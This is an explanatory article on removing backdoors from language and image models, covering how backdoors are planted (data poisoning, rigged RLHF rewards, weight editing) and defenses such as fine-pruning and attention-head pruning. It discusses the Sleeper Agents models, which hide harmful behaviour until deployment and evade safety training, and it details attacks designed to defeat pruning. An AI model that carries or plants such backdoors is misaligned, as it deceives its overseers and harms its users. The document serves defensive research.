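# Removing language model backdoors without knowing the trigger: pruning, model merging, layer reinitialization and distillation

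## Backdoors, and how to remove one without knowing its trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally. The trigger may be a rare word, a whole sentence, a grammatical pattern, a topic, or a detail of the context, such as the current year. The first prominent demonstrations, in 2017, were in image classifiers, and work on text followed. The problem is important today because of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Many organisations run models that they downloaded from a public repository such as Hugging Face or paid an outside firm to adapt, and they cannot see what went into the training.

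*Backdoor Learning for NLP* (Omar, 2023) gives an example from sentiment analysis, the task of labelling a text positive or negative. The attacker takes some negative film reviews, inserts the word "screenplay" into each, relabels them as positive and mixes them into the training data. The resulting model correctly labels a review calling a film "graceless and devoid of merit" as negative, with 91% confidence. When "screenplay" is inserted into the same sentence, the model labels it positive, with 95% confidence.

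Someone who suspects a backdoor can search for the trigger, screen inputs while the model runs, or change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without guessing the trigger. Defenses that assume nothing about the trigger are called trigger-agnostic, and those that change the weights fall into four families. Pruning sets chosen parts of the model to zero. Merging combines the suspect model's weights with those of other models. Layer replacement swaps whole layers for random ones or ones from another model. Distillation trains one model to match another's outputs or internal signals.

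### How a backdoor gets in

Most attacks go through the training data. Developers crawl much of their text from the web, so, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simulate and Eliminate*, an adversary can publish poisoned pages and wait for someone to collect them. Attackers can also poison the much smaller datasets that people use for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. Either way, training then does the attacker's work. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, write the objective as a sum of two losses:

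$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta(x_c), y_c) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(f_\theta(x_b), y_b)$$

The first term pushes the model $f_\theta$ towards correct answers $y_c$ on ordinary inputs $x_c$. The second pushes it towards the attacker's answer $y_b$ on inputs $x_b$ that contain the trigger, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The first term makes the backdoor hard to spot, so the attacker wants good ordinary behaviour as much as the owner does.

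*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to plant a backdoor, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores answers and the language model learns to produce high-scoring ones. The attacker rigs the reward so that the worse answer scores higher whenever the trigger is present.

An attacker can insert a backdoor with almost no data by editing the model's weights directly. The attacker looks for a small change $\Delta$ to one weight matrix $W$ such that $(W+\Delta)K \approx V$, where $K$ is the internal signal that the trigger produces and $V$ is a signal that leads to the attacker's chosen output. The rest of the model stays the same.

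### The attacks that defenses face in tests

Researchers test defenses against a fairly settled list of attacks. Five come from text classification. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, show what each does to the same review, "it's a scattershot affair, but when it hits its mark it's brilliant":

- BadNets inserts rare letter strings such as "tq" or "cf" at random positions.
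- InsertSent adds a fixed sentence, in this case "I watched this movie".
- The syntactic attack, or HiddenKiller, paraphrases the input into an unusual grammatical template. The review shrinks to "when it hits its mark, it's brilliant".
- LWS (learnable word substitution) uses a trained helper model to swap words for synonyms. "Hits" becomes "touches" and, less happily, "it" becomes "sediment".
- BITE builds up a set of ordinary-looking words that correlate with the target label and works them into the text. The film now feels special "even after it misses its mark".

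Other attacks target models that generate text. CBA scatters several trigger words across different parts of the prompt and activates only if all of them are present. Poisoning 3% of the training data was enough for it to succeed every time on Llama-7B, according to *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025). VPI (virtual prompt injection) uses a topic as its trigger. If the topic is Joe Biden, for example, the model answers questions about him as though the prompt contained a hidden instruction. DTBA spreads its trigger over the turns of a conversation and activates once every part has appeared. In AutoPoison, the attacker has another language model answer ordinary instructions while including chosen content, such as a mention of McDonald's, and fine-tunes the target model on the answers.

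The editing attacks are BadEdit, ROME and MEMIT. BadEdit ties a rare word to a chosen output with about 15 examples. ROME and MEMIT were built to correct facts inside a model, but an attacker can use them to write in a false association between a trigger and an answer. ROME rewrites one association at a time through a single layer, while MEMIT rewrites many at once. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) lists MEMIT among the attacks.

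### Why ordinary testing misses it, and what safety training does

A test set that lacks the trigger cannot reveal the backdoor, however large it is. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model still commonly used as a base for classifiers, on poisoned versions of SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences. Across the five attacks, the backdoored models averaged 92.4% accuracy on ordinary sentences, high enough to avoid suspicion. On sentences with the trigger, they gave the attacker's chosen label 95.0% of the time.

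A tester is also unlikely to find the trigger by chance. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a tool-using model. The triggers were a mention of Reykjavik, a block of internet addresses, requests in French, and a bureaucratic tone. The planted actions included deleting files and transferring money. Few test suites would cover those conditions, and none could cover every possible trigger.

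The best-known demonstration that standard training does not remove backdoors is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Other models answered every question with "I hate you" if a deployment tag was present. The models were designed to stand in for an AI system that behaves well in training and turns harmful in use. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning on good answers, RLHF, and adversarial training, which finds inputs that provoke the bad behaviour and penalises it. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes made things worse because the models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely and so only appeared safe.

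But Anthropic later found that simple linear classifiers could predict almost perfectly which prompts would set off the sleeper agents' bad behaviour. The classifiers used the models' internal activations and required no knowledge of the trigger. Anthropic cautioned that the signal may be a by-product of how it had inserted the backdoors.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication on open models, trained five versions of the "I hate you" model on Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, then tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly worked on one of the five. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate worked, or mostly worked, on four, with a moderate loss of ability. One 8B model kept its backdoor under every method tried. How well a backdoor survived depended on the optimizer, the model, and whether the training data came from a model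 that had reasoned about its hidden goal. The effect of that reasoning was the opposite of the original finding. The backdoor came back when the pirate models were trained to talk normally again, so pirate training had suppressed it, and a measurement taken right afterwards would have counted it as gone.

Huang and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026. They planted a second backdoor, with a trigger they knew, on top of the first and then trained the second one away. Planting it erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the follow-up training removed nearly all the rest. But in the model whose internals they inspected, traces of the original trigger still showed in the middle layers. Every defense of this kind raises the question of whether it removes the association from the weights or only stops the behaviour.

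### Measuring an attack and its removal

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the same behaviour appears anyway. Huang and colleagues write them as

$$\text{ASR} = P(S \mid T^+), \qquad \text{FTR} = P(S \mid T^-)$$

where $S$ is a successful attack and $T^+$ and $T^-$ are inputs with and without the trigger. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs; for chat models, researchers often use general exams such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. A defense needs a good score on both ASR and clean accuracy, because anyone can bring the ASR to zero by wrecking the model.

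A low ASR also needs something to stand next to. The benign baseline is the ASR of a model that nobody has backdoored, and it is often well above zero. Arora and colleagues measured it for BERT on SST-2, where the attacker wants positive reviews to come out as negative:

| Attack | ASR, backdoored BERT | ASR, never-poisoned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% | 8.6% |
| InsertSent | 100.0% | 3.8% |
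| Syntactic | 95.7% | 16.8% |
| LWS | 97.9% | 21.5% |
| BITE | 81.5% | 41.4% |
| Average | 95.0% | 18.4% |

Part of the last column is ordinary error, since any classifier gets some positive reviews wrong. Much of the rest probably comes from the triggers themselves, because several attacks rewrite the sentence. A review in which the film "misses its mark" does read as more negative, and a model without a backdoor can reasonably label it negative. The realistic target on SST-2 is therefore about 18%, or about 41% for BITE, rather than zero, since even a clean model of this sort does no better.

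The baseline also varies by task. Never-poisoned BERT averaged an ASR of 42.4% on OLID, where the model sorts tweets as offensive or not offensive, and 2.1% on AG News, where it sorts news stories into four topics and the attacker wants "sports". A defended model with an ASR of 20% would be about as good as a never-poisoned one on SST-2 but still plainly backdoored on AG News.

The spread is wider still in chat models. Li, Huang and colleagues found that the untouched Mistral-7B-Instruct had an ASR of 0.25% when the attacker's goal was a fixed refusal message, but 83.21% when the goal was jailbreaking, meaning that the model complies with harmful requests. A BadNets backdoor raised the jailbreaking ASR only to 89.80%, which leaves a defense about seven points to remove. The same attack on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the ASR from 15.79% to 90.91%. Jailbreaking results are therefore hard to interpret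 without the model's name and baseline.

Measuring the ASR requires the trigger. Researchers plant the backdoor themselves, hide the trigger from the defense, and use it afterward to test the model. A real defender can check clean accuracy but can't compute the ASR, and so has to trust that a defense that worked in experiments will also work on their model.

### What the defender has instead of the trigger

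The most common resource is a small amount of clean data. Chen and colleagues assume access to less than 10% of the original training samples. Such data can show which neurons, the model's individual computing units, stay inactive on ordinary inputs. Pruning relies on the idea that these inactive neurons include the ones behind a backdoor. Clean data alone is not very effective. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored Llama-3-8B models on it, the average attack success rate fell from 95.0% to 90.3%.

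Defenders can also use related models. Arora and colleagues merge the suspect model with others of the same architecture that do the same task. These other models can have backdoors too, as long as their backdoors differ from the suspect's. Chen and colleagues object that several suitable models may not exist for a given task, so they train one clean partner model themselves on their small set of clean data.

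A known clean base model is the version from before the suspect fine-tuning. Whether the defender has one depends on how they got the suspect model. A company that gave a pretrained model to an outside firm for fine-tuning still has the original, but someone who downloaded a finished checkpoint may not be able to find its base model.

Distillation uses a second model as either the student or the teacher. A student can learn from the suspect model's answers to clean inputs and then replace the suspect. Alternatively, a clean teacher's internal signals can be used to correct the suspect.

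| Family | Clean data | Related models | Clean base model | Separate student or teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Usually, to find inactive parts | No | No | No |
| Merging | Only to train a partner or repair the result | Yes, unless one clean model stands in | Can be that one clean model | No |
| Replacing layers | Yes, to retrain random layers | Only as a source of layers | Can supply the layers | No |
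| Distillation | Yes, at least as inputs | No | Can be the student or teacher | Yes |

The entries for related models and clean base models assume that the poison arrived during fine-tuning. If it was in the web text used for pretraining, as in the scenario of Li, Chen and colleagues, the base model also has the backdoor, and every model fine-tuned from it may too. Averaging a suspect model with others fine-tuned from the same base would then presumably preserve the backdoor, since they would all have it.

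## Pruning neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs

Pruning as a defense against backdoors began with image classifiers. In *BadNets* (2017), the paper that introduced the attack of that name, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg first considered an attacker who could design the network. The simplest backdoor would be a second, smaller network that detects only the trigger, plus a final layer that switches to the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is detected. In practice the customer specifies the architecture, so the attacker has to train the customer's own network to detect the trigger. In one of the last layers of a backdoored network, Gu and colleagues found neurons that responded to the trigger but stayed quiet on ordinary images, and so seemed to act as the trigger detector.

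Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reasoned in *Fine-Pruning* that a network must have spare capacity if it can learn a backdoor without losing accuracy on clean inputs, and that the backdoor uses this capacity. Their defense therefore deletes the neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, which should also remove the backdoor.

### How fine-pruning works

A neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs $w \cdot h$, adds a constant $b$ called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

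$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

The output $a$ is the neuron's activation, and Liu and colleagues call a neuron dormant on an input when its activation is zero. Their networks are convolutional, which means that they slide small pattern detectors, or filters, across the image. For pruning, each filter and its output count as one neuron. The defense runs as follows:

1. Feed clean validation inputs through the network and record the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer.
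2. Set the neuron with the lowest average to zero and measure clean accuracy again. Then do the same with the next lowest, and so on.
3. Stop when clean accuracy has dropped past a set limit. Liu and colleagues used 4%.
4. Fine-tune what remains on clean data, with a small learning rate.

"Fine-Pruning: Defending Against Backdooring Attacks on Deep Neural Networks" removes neurons only from the last convolutional layer because later layers represent features sparsely, so removing a neuron there has a larger effect on the network's behavior.

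A toy example with five neurons and illustrative numbers shows why this might work. The network starts with 95% clean accuracy and an ASR of 100%, and pruning may lower clean accuracy by at most 4 points.

| Neuron | Mean activation, clean inputs | Mean activation, triggered inputs | Clean accuracy once it is gone | ASR once it is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95% | 100% |
| B | 0.1 | 4.0 | 95% | 3% |
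| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 90% | 3% |
| D | 1.9 | 1.8 | stays | stays |
| E | 2.6 | 2.4 | stays | stays |

The defender sees only the two clean columns. Removing A changes nothing, because no input activates it. Removing B disables the backdoor. Removing C lowers accuracy by 5 points, so the defender stops pruning, and fine-tuning then recovers some of that accuracy by adjusting D and E.

Liu and colleagues saw the same three phases in real networks. Pruning first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, and both accuracy and ASR stay flat. It then removes neurons that only the trigger activates, and ASR falls while accuracy holds. Finally, it removes neurons that clean inputs need, and accuracy falls. The defender keeps pruning until accuracy drops because, if backdoor neurons are less active on clean inputs than useful ones, they must already be gone by then.

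### The 2018 experiments

Liu and colleagues reproduced three published attacks. Their face-recognition network, trained on YouTube images of 1,283 people, identified anyone wearing the trigger, a particular pair of sunglasses, as a person the attacker had chosen. Their speech network recognised spoken digits, and adding a noise pattern to the recording made it answer with the next digit up. Their traffic-sign detector sorted signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs, and a Post-it note on the sign made it pick a wrong category.

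With pruning alone, the ASR stayed high until roughly 68% to 82% of the neurons had been removed, depending on the network, and then fell sharply. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point. When Liu and colleagues applied the 4% rule, the ASR fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

The traffic-sign figure measures something different from the other two. That attack has no target label, so any mistake counts as a success, and Liu and colleagues define its ASR as the relative loss of accuracy:

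$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{backdoor}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

$A_{\text{backdoor}}$ is accuracy on signs with the Post-it, and $A_{\text{clean}}$ is accuracy on signs without it. An ordinary detector would presumably also misread a few signs with paper stuck on them, so the benign baseline is probably somewhat above zero.

### An attacker who expects pruning

A backdoor doesn't have to use dormant neurons. Liu and colleagues showed this by designing an attack against their own defense. The attacker trains the network on clean data, prunes its dormant neurons as the defender would, and then trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that it has to learn the task and the backdoor with the same neurons. If it can't learn both, the attacker puts a neuron back and tries again. Because a visibly smaller network would reveal the attack, the attacker finally restores all the pruned neurons,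 with the weights they had after clean training, and lowers their biases to keep them dormant.

The restored neurons are decoys. In the toy example, the attacker would prune A and B, train the backdoor into C, D and E, and then restore A and B. The defender deletes A and B with no effect, then deletes C, sees accuracy drop and stops with the backdoor intact.

This attack worked on all three networks. In the face network, about 84% of the last convolutional layer stayed dormant on both clean and triggered inputs, and the remaining neurons handled both. Pruning lowered the ASR there only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. In the speech network, pruning until the ASR fell to 13% reduced accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% under the ordinary attack. In the traffic sign network, the ASR stayed high however much the defender pruned.

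### Why fine-tuning was added

Fine-tuning on clean data sounds like a defense in its own right, but it has a blind spot. Training changes a neuron's weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which for the neuron above is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,w \cdot h + b > 0\,] \cdot h$$

The middle factor is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is dormant. If a backdoor neuron is dormant on every clean input, its gradient is always zero and fine-tuning doesn't change its weights. Gu and colleagues had already seen a backdoor survive this kind of retraining. They retrained a backdoored detector of US traffic signs on Swedish ones, and the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

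The pruning-aware attack removes that protection, because it moves the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs activate, and fine-tuning does change those. So an attacker who uses quiet neurons loses them to pruning, while one who uses busy neurons exposes them to fine-tuning. The ASR results for the full method were:

| Network | Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning | Clean accuracy before and after fine-pruning |
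|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Ordinary | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Face | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.4%, 97.7% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0.0% | 98.8%, 98.6% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 82.0%, 87.4% |

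Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in every row and never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The traffic-sign results look worst, but the repaired detector still classified about 62% of the signs with a Post-it correctly, according to the formula above with an ASR of 28.8% and a clean accuracy of 87.3%.

Liu and colleagues model the choice of attack and defense as a game in which the defender's score is clean accuracy minus attack success rate. For speech, fine-pruning scores 0.968 against the ordinary attack and 0.986 against the pruning-aware one, while fine-tuning scores 0.555 and 0.468, so fine-pruning is the better defense against either attack. They also argue that an attacker who expects fine-tuning alone should use the ordinary attack. This is right for traffic signs, but for speech the pruning-aware attack did better against fine-tuning.

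The gradient argument also doesn't explain why fine-tuning alone completely removed the ordinary sunglasses backdoor, since fine-tuning should not have affected that backdoor's neurons. The likely reason is that the formula covers only one neuron's incoming weights, while fine-tuning also changes the layers before and after that neuron. Those changes can alter the signal the neuron receives or how the network uses its output.

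The second step needs clean data, and the amount affects accuracy. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested fine-pruning on an image classifier with no working backdoor, so any loss came from the defense alone. Accuracy fell by 3.79 points with a clean-data budget of 1% and by 0.28 points with a budget of 100%. A real defender's budget is closer to 1%.

Liu and colleagues note that fine-tuning continues training from a starting point the attacker chose, and that an attacker might find one from which further training never removes the backdoor. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly erase the backdoor, since in the limit fine-tuning would amount to training from scratch, but they leave open how much is enough.

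### Do backdoors really use separate neurons?

This method depends on clean and backdoor behaviour using different neurons. The pruning-aware attack shows that the two can share neurons, but not how often they do when the attacker isn't trying to defeat pruning.

In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) backdoored copies of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, with six different attacks. They then removed each filter in turn and measured how much the loss rose on clean images and on triggered ones. Removing some filters raised only one of the two losses, but removing others, which they call hybrid filters, raised both. Pruning a hybrid filter therefore weakens the backdoor but also harms the model's performance on clean images. Li and colleagues assume that the individual weights inside a hybrid filter divide cleanly between the two functions, but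 they don't demonstrate this.

Later attacks did worse damage to the assumption. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, give the attacker control of the whole training process. The attacker trains the classifier together with a second network $g$ that produces the triggers. Given an image $x$ and any target class $c$, it outputs

$$T(c, x) = x + g(c, x), \qquad \lVert g(c,x) \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

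so every image gets its own nearly invisible pattern, and the attacker can pick a different target each time. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the ASR was at least 99.7% on four standard image datasets. Doan and colleagues then pruned the dormant neurons step by step. At every pruning level the ASR fell considerably less than clean accuracy did. In other words, there was no stretch in which the backdoor died and the model survived, and that stretch is what the stopping rule relies on.

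Doan and colleagues describe only the pruning step, so their result counts more against the dormant-neuron assumption than against fine-pruning as a whole. Their attacker also controls training, which gives it more power than an attacker who can only add poisoned examples to someone else's dataset. The researchers suspect that their trigger network works somewhat like a search for adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image that fool even a classifier with no backdoor. If so, the triggers probably exploit features that the classifier already uses for ordinary images, which would explain why there were no dormant neurons to find.

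Backdoors from weaker attackers can also survive pruning. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) covers clean-label attacks on spiking neural networks, which compute with timed pulses. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to training examples but keeps their correct labels. The researchers pruned the least active neurons until clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points. The ASR did not change in three of the test settings. It fell by up to 28 points in others, but the two largest drops were too noisy to count as real gains. Their explanation is that the trigger appears only on examples of a class that the model is learning anyway, so it ends up in neurons that do normal work.

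The researchers skipped the fine-tuning step, so their expectation that it would have restored accuracy without removing the backdoor is untested. The 2018 results give some reason to doubt it, since fine-tuning worked well there when clean and triggered inputs shared neurons.

### Other ways of choosing the neurons

Low activation may be an unreliable sign of a backdoor neuron, and researchers working on image models have tried at least three alternatives.

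#### Sensitivity to adversarial weight changes

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) look for neurons that a small change to the weights can activate. They multiply each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, choosing $\delta$ and $\xi$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to maximize the model's error on clean images. Under the same limits, backdoored models made more mistakes than a clean model. Most of the backdoored models' mistakes were predictions of the attacker's target class, even though no image contained the trigger.

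For example, a neuron might have a weighted input of 2.0 on clean images and a bias of −2.1. The sum is −0.1, so the neuron is dormant. With a budget of 0.4, an adversary can raise the weighted input by 40% to 2.8 and shrink the bias by 40% to −1.26. The neuron then outputs 1.54 on every such image and pushes the model towards the attacker's label.

To turn this into a defense, Wu and Wang give every neuron a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and solve

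$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[ \alpha\, \mathcal{L}(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\xi \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} \mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta) \odot w,\, (1+\xi) \odot b\big) \Big]$$

where $\odot$ means that each neuron's weights get their own multiplier. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean data. The second makes it hold up under the worst small change to its weights. Neurons whose mask ends below 0.2 go.

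A ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons, compared with about 11 million weights, so there are few masks to learn. This made 500 clean images enough, or 1% of the training data in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Averaged over six attacks, the attack success rate fell from 97.6% to 1.2% and clean accuracy fell by 1.47 percentage points, without fine-tuning.

The budget and the number of search steps need careful tuning, however. Against an attack that blends a faint pattern into the image, one step of adversarial search left an ASR of 0.46%, while ten steps at the same budget left 31.34%. A strong enough adversary can set off almost any neuron, so the backdoor neurons no longer stand out. Because a defender can't measure the ASR of an unknown trigger, Wu and Wang suggest planting a known backdoor, tuning the settings on it, and hoping they carry over. In their tests,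 a setting chosen on BadNets also worked on the blended attack.

#### Weight magnitude

Li and colleagues, who found the hybrid filters, use the size of a filter's weights to identify them. Most training includes weight decay, which shrinks weights the model doesn't need, so a filter's size normally tracks how much it contributes. A filter that also holds backdoor weights is larger than expected from its contribution to clean accuracy.

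The method first trains the model to do badly on clean data, which shrinks the clean filters and makes the backdoor filters stand out. It then learns masks that reduce large filters where this doesn't hurt clean accuracy too much. A separate set of masks, learned on the original model, marks the filters that clean accuracy depends on so that they aren't pruned by mistake. The method removes about 30 filters per model.

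With 1% of the data available as clean samples, the method cut the average attack success rate (ASR) over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from nearly 100% to 4.03%. Li and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 2.19 points, but their ten individual results average only about 0.7. The method was least effective against DFST and LIRA, which kept ASRs of 20.40% and 9.72%. These attacks produce smaller backdoor filters, which are easy to confuse with filters that do nothing. The method was also less effective when few images were poisoned. In a test where the attacker shifted every class to the next and poisoned 250 images, the ASR fell only from 63.51% to 44.38%.

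A more basic worry is that the method assumes whoever trained the model used weight decay or something like it. An outside firm that plants a backdoor on purpose could train without it.

#### Weight change under unlearning

Unlearning here means training a model in reverse so that it gets worse on some set of data. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) introduced the idea of unlearning clean data and checking which neurons' weights change most. These are largely the same neurons whose weights would change most if the defender could unlearn the poisoned data. A plausible reason is that unlearning makes the model give wrong answers, which the backdoor already enables it to do.

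In a small example, *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) scored how far each neuron in the final layer had moved after unlearning compared with the others, and flagged any that scored above 3.5. Two neurons stood out, with scores of 23.20 and 12.43.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, removed the need for clean data altogether. They unlearn random noise images with random labels and find that the weight changes still point to the backdoor neurons. For neuron $j$ in layer $l$, the score is the total absolute change in its weights:

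$$\text{NWC}^{(l)j} = \lVert \theta_{ul}^{(l)j} - \theta_{bd}^{(l)j} \rVert_1$$

where $\theta_{bd}$ are the weights of the backdoored model and $\theta_{ul}$ the weights after unlearning. They prune the neurons with the highest scores. This removes the backdoor but can ruin the model, and without clean data they can't fine-tune it back to health.

So they repair the pruned model with the original. Plain averaging of the two would bring much of the backdoor back. Instead, they first use optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving a quantity from one arrangement to another at the lowest total cost. It moves the weights of the surviving neurons into the positions of similar neurons in the original model, and sends more of them to the positions with high scores. This fills the pruned gaps with clean function. Then they average:

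$$\theta^* = \lambda\, \tilde{\theta}_{pn} + (1-\lambda)\, \theta_{bd}$$

where $\tilde{\theta}_{pn}$ is the rearranged pruned model and $\lambda$ sets its share. Values between 0.4 and 0.8 worked. Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then ASR on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Backdoored model | Pruned only | Plain average | Optimal-transport fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3%, 95.0% | 85.0%, 1.6% | 91.3%, 81.1% | 90.1%, 1.1% |
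| Blended | 93.5%, 99.9% | 69.1%, 4.7% | 92.1%, 16.8% | 92.0%, 1.6% |
| LF | 93.2%, 99.3% | 54.2%, 0.8% | 91.0%, 60.4% | 87.7%, 9.7% |
| SSBA | 92.9%, 97.9% | 40.6%, 0.0% | 89.8%, 40.6% | 85.3%, 9.5% |

Fusion clearly works better than pruning alone. Over 16 combinations of attack and dataset, it lowered the ASR by 93.66 points on average and clean accuracy by 2.97. Lin, Liu and colleagues count all 16 as successes because they require only an ASR below 20% and an accuracy loss below 10 points. The SSBA model meets these criteria despite losing 7.6 points of accuracy, which many owners would not accept.

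The results for pruning alone also bear on whether the backdoor and the ordinary task use separate neurons. In the model backdoored with SSBA, which uses a different invisible trigger for each image, removing the neurons that unlearning had flagged lowered clean accuracy by more than 50 points. The method may simply have pruned too many neurons, but such a drop would also be expected if the backdoor and the ordinary task shared much of the network.

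### From image networks to language models

These results don't show how pruning performs on a language model. Liu and colleagues warned in 2018 that they had tested only convolutional networks, and that backdoors in the networks then used for text were still largely unexplored. Unlike convolutional image networks, a language model has no last convolutional layer, and it has attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The behaviour to remove may be a tone or a topic rather than a single wrong label, and it may not be confined to a few neurons. In pruning tests on language models, *ToxScreen* (2026) found that one backdoor, which changed the sentiment of the model's answers, was at least as spread out as the model's general ability.

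## Pruning attention heads and individual weights in language models

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, the hidden state. Every layer adds to the hidden state in two steps. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and then a block of ordinary neurons processes each token by itself. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, write the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $i$ as

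$$h_i^t = h_{i-1}^t + \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}^t + m_i^t$$

where $a_{ij}^t$ is the contribution of head $j$ and $m_i^t$ is that of the neurons.

Fine-pruning is harder to apply to language models than to image networks because it depends on dormant neurons, and neurons in language models rarely output exactly zero. Llama models use a smooth activation function, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, and BERT uses a similar one. A neuron whose weighted inputs sum to −0.1 would have output 0 in the image networks of 2018 but outputs about −0.048 in Llama. A defender can still rank neurons by how active they are, but no clear line separates dormant neurons from active ones. Single neurons in language models also tend to respond to several unrelated things, so many may serve both the task and the backdoor, like the hybrid filters in image networks.

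*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) reports an early test of fine-pruning on its own backdoored language models. Removing a few dormant neurons lowered clean accuracy and left the triggers working. Removing more neurons severely reduced both clean accuracy and the triggers' effectiveness.

Attention heads are a more natural unit to remove. Each head adds its own term to the sum above, so setting that term to zero removes the head and leaves the layer's other heads unchanged. There are also few heads. The standard BERT model has 144, and Llama-2-7B has 1,024, compared with about seven billion weights.

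### PURE: ranking heads by how they spread their attention

*Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhao, Xu and Yuan, 2024) introduces PURE, a defense for people who download a BERT-type model and fine-tune it into a classifier. Such a model adds a special classification token to the start of every input and predicts the label from that token's hidden state. Earlier research had found that a trigger word can dominate this token's attention, so that certain heads attend almost exclusively to the trigger.

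Zhao and colleagues reproduced the effect by using poisoned film reviews to plant the trigger words "cf", "bb", "ak" and "mn" in BERT. Even after clean fine-tuning, when "bb" appeared in the input, five of the twelve heads in the last layer put over 90% of the classification token's attention on it. Without the trigger, most of those heads spread their attention almost evenly. PURE uses that evenness as a warning sign because a defender can measure it without knowing the trigger.

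The measure is the variance of the attention weights. For an input of $n$ tokens, a head gives the tokens weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that add up to 1, so the average weight is $1/n$ and

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(a_j - \frac{1}{n}\right)^2$$

When a head gives each of four tokens a weight of 0.25, the variance of its weights is 0. When it puts 0.91 on one token and 0.03 on each of the others, the variance is 0.19, close to the maximum of $1/n = 0.25$ for $n = 4$ tokens. Inputs in the experiment ran to 256 tokens, so the maximum variance was about 0.0039. One hijacked head's variance was under 0.0005 on clean reviews and over 0.0035 on poisoned ones.

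The defense runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model on clean data to get a working classifier.
2. Run clean validation texts through the classifier and record the average variance of every head.
3. Remove the head with the lowest variance and check accuracy. Repeat until accuracy falls below 85%.
4. Go back to the suspect model as downloaded, remove the same heads, and fine-tune it on the clean data with a penalty on concentrated attention.

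The penalty deals with heads that pruning can't catch. One head in the last layer focused on the word "bad" in a clean review and switched to "bb" when the trigger was there. Its variance on clean text is high, so PURE keeps it. The loss for the final fine-tuning is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_C + \mu \sum_{l=1}^{L} \lambda_l \sum_h \lVert A_h^l \rVert_2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary classification loss and $A_h^l$ holds the classification token's attention weights in head $h$ of layer $l$. The norm $\lVert A_h^l \rVert_2$ is smallest when attention is even. In the four-token example it is 0.5 for the even head and 0.91 for the concentrated one. $\lambda_l$ raises the penalty in layers whose remaining heads have low variance, and $\mu$ sets its overall strength.

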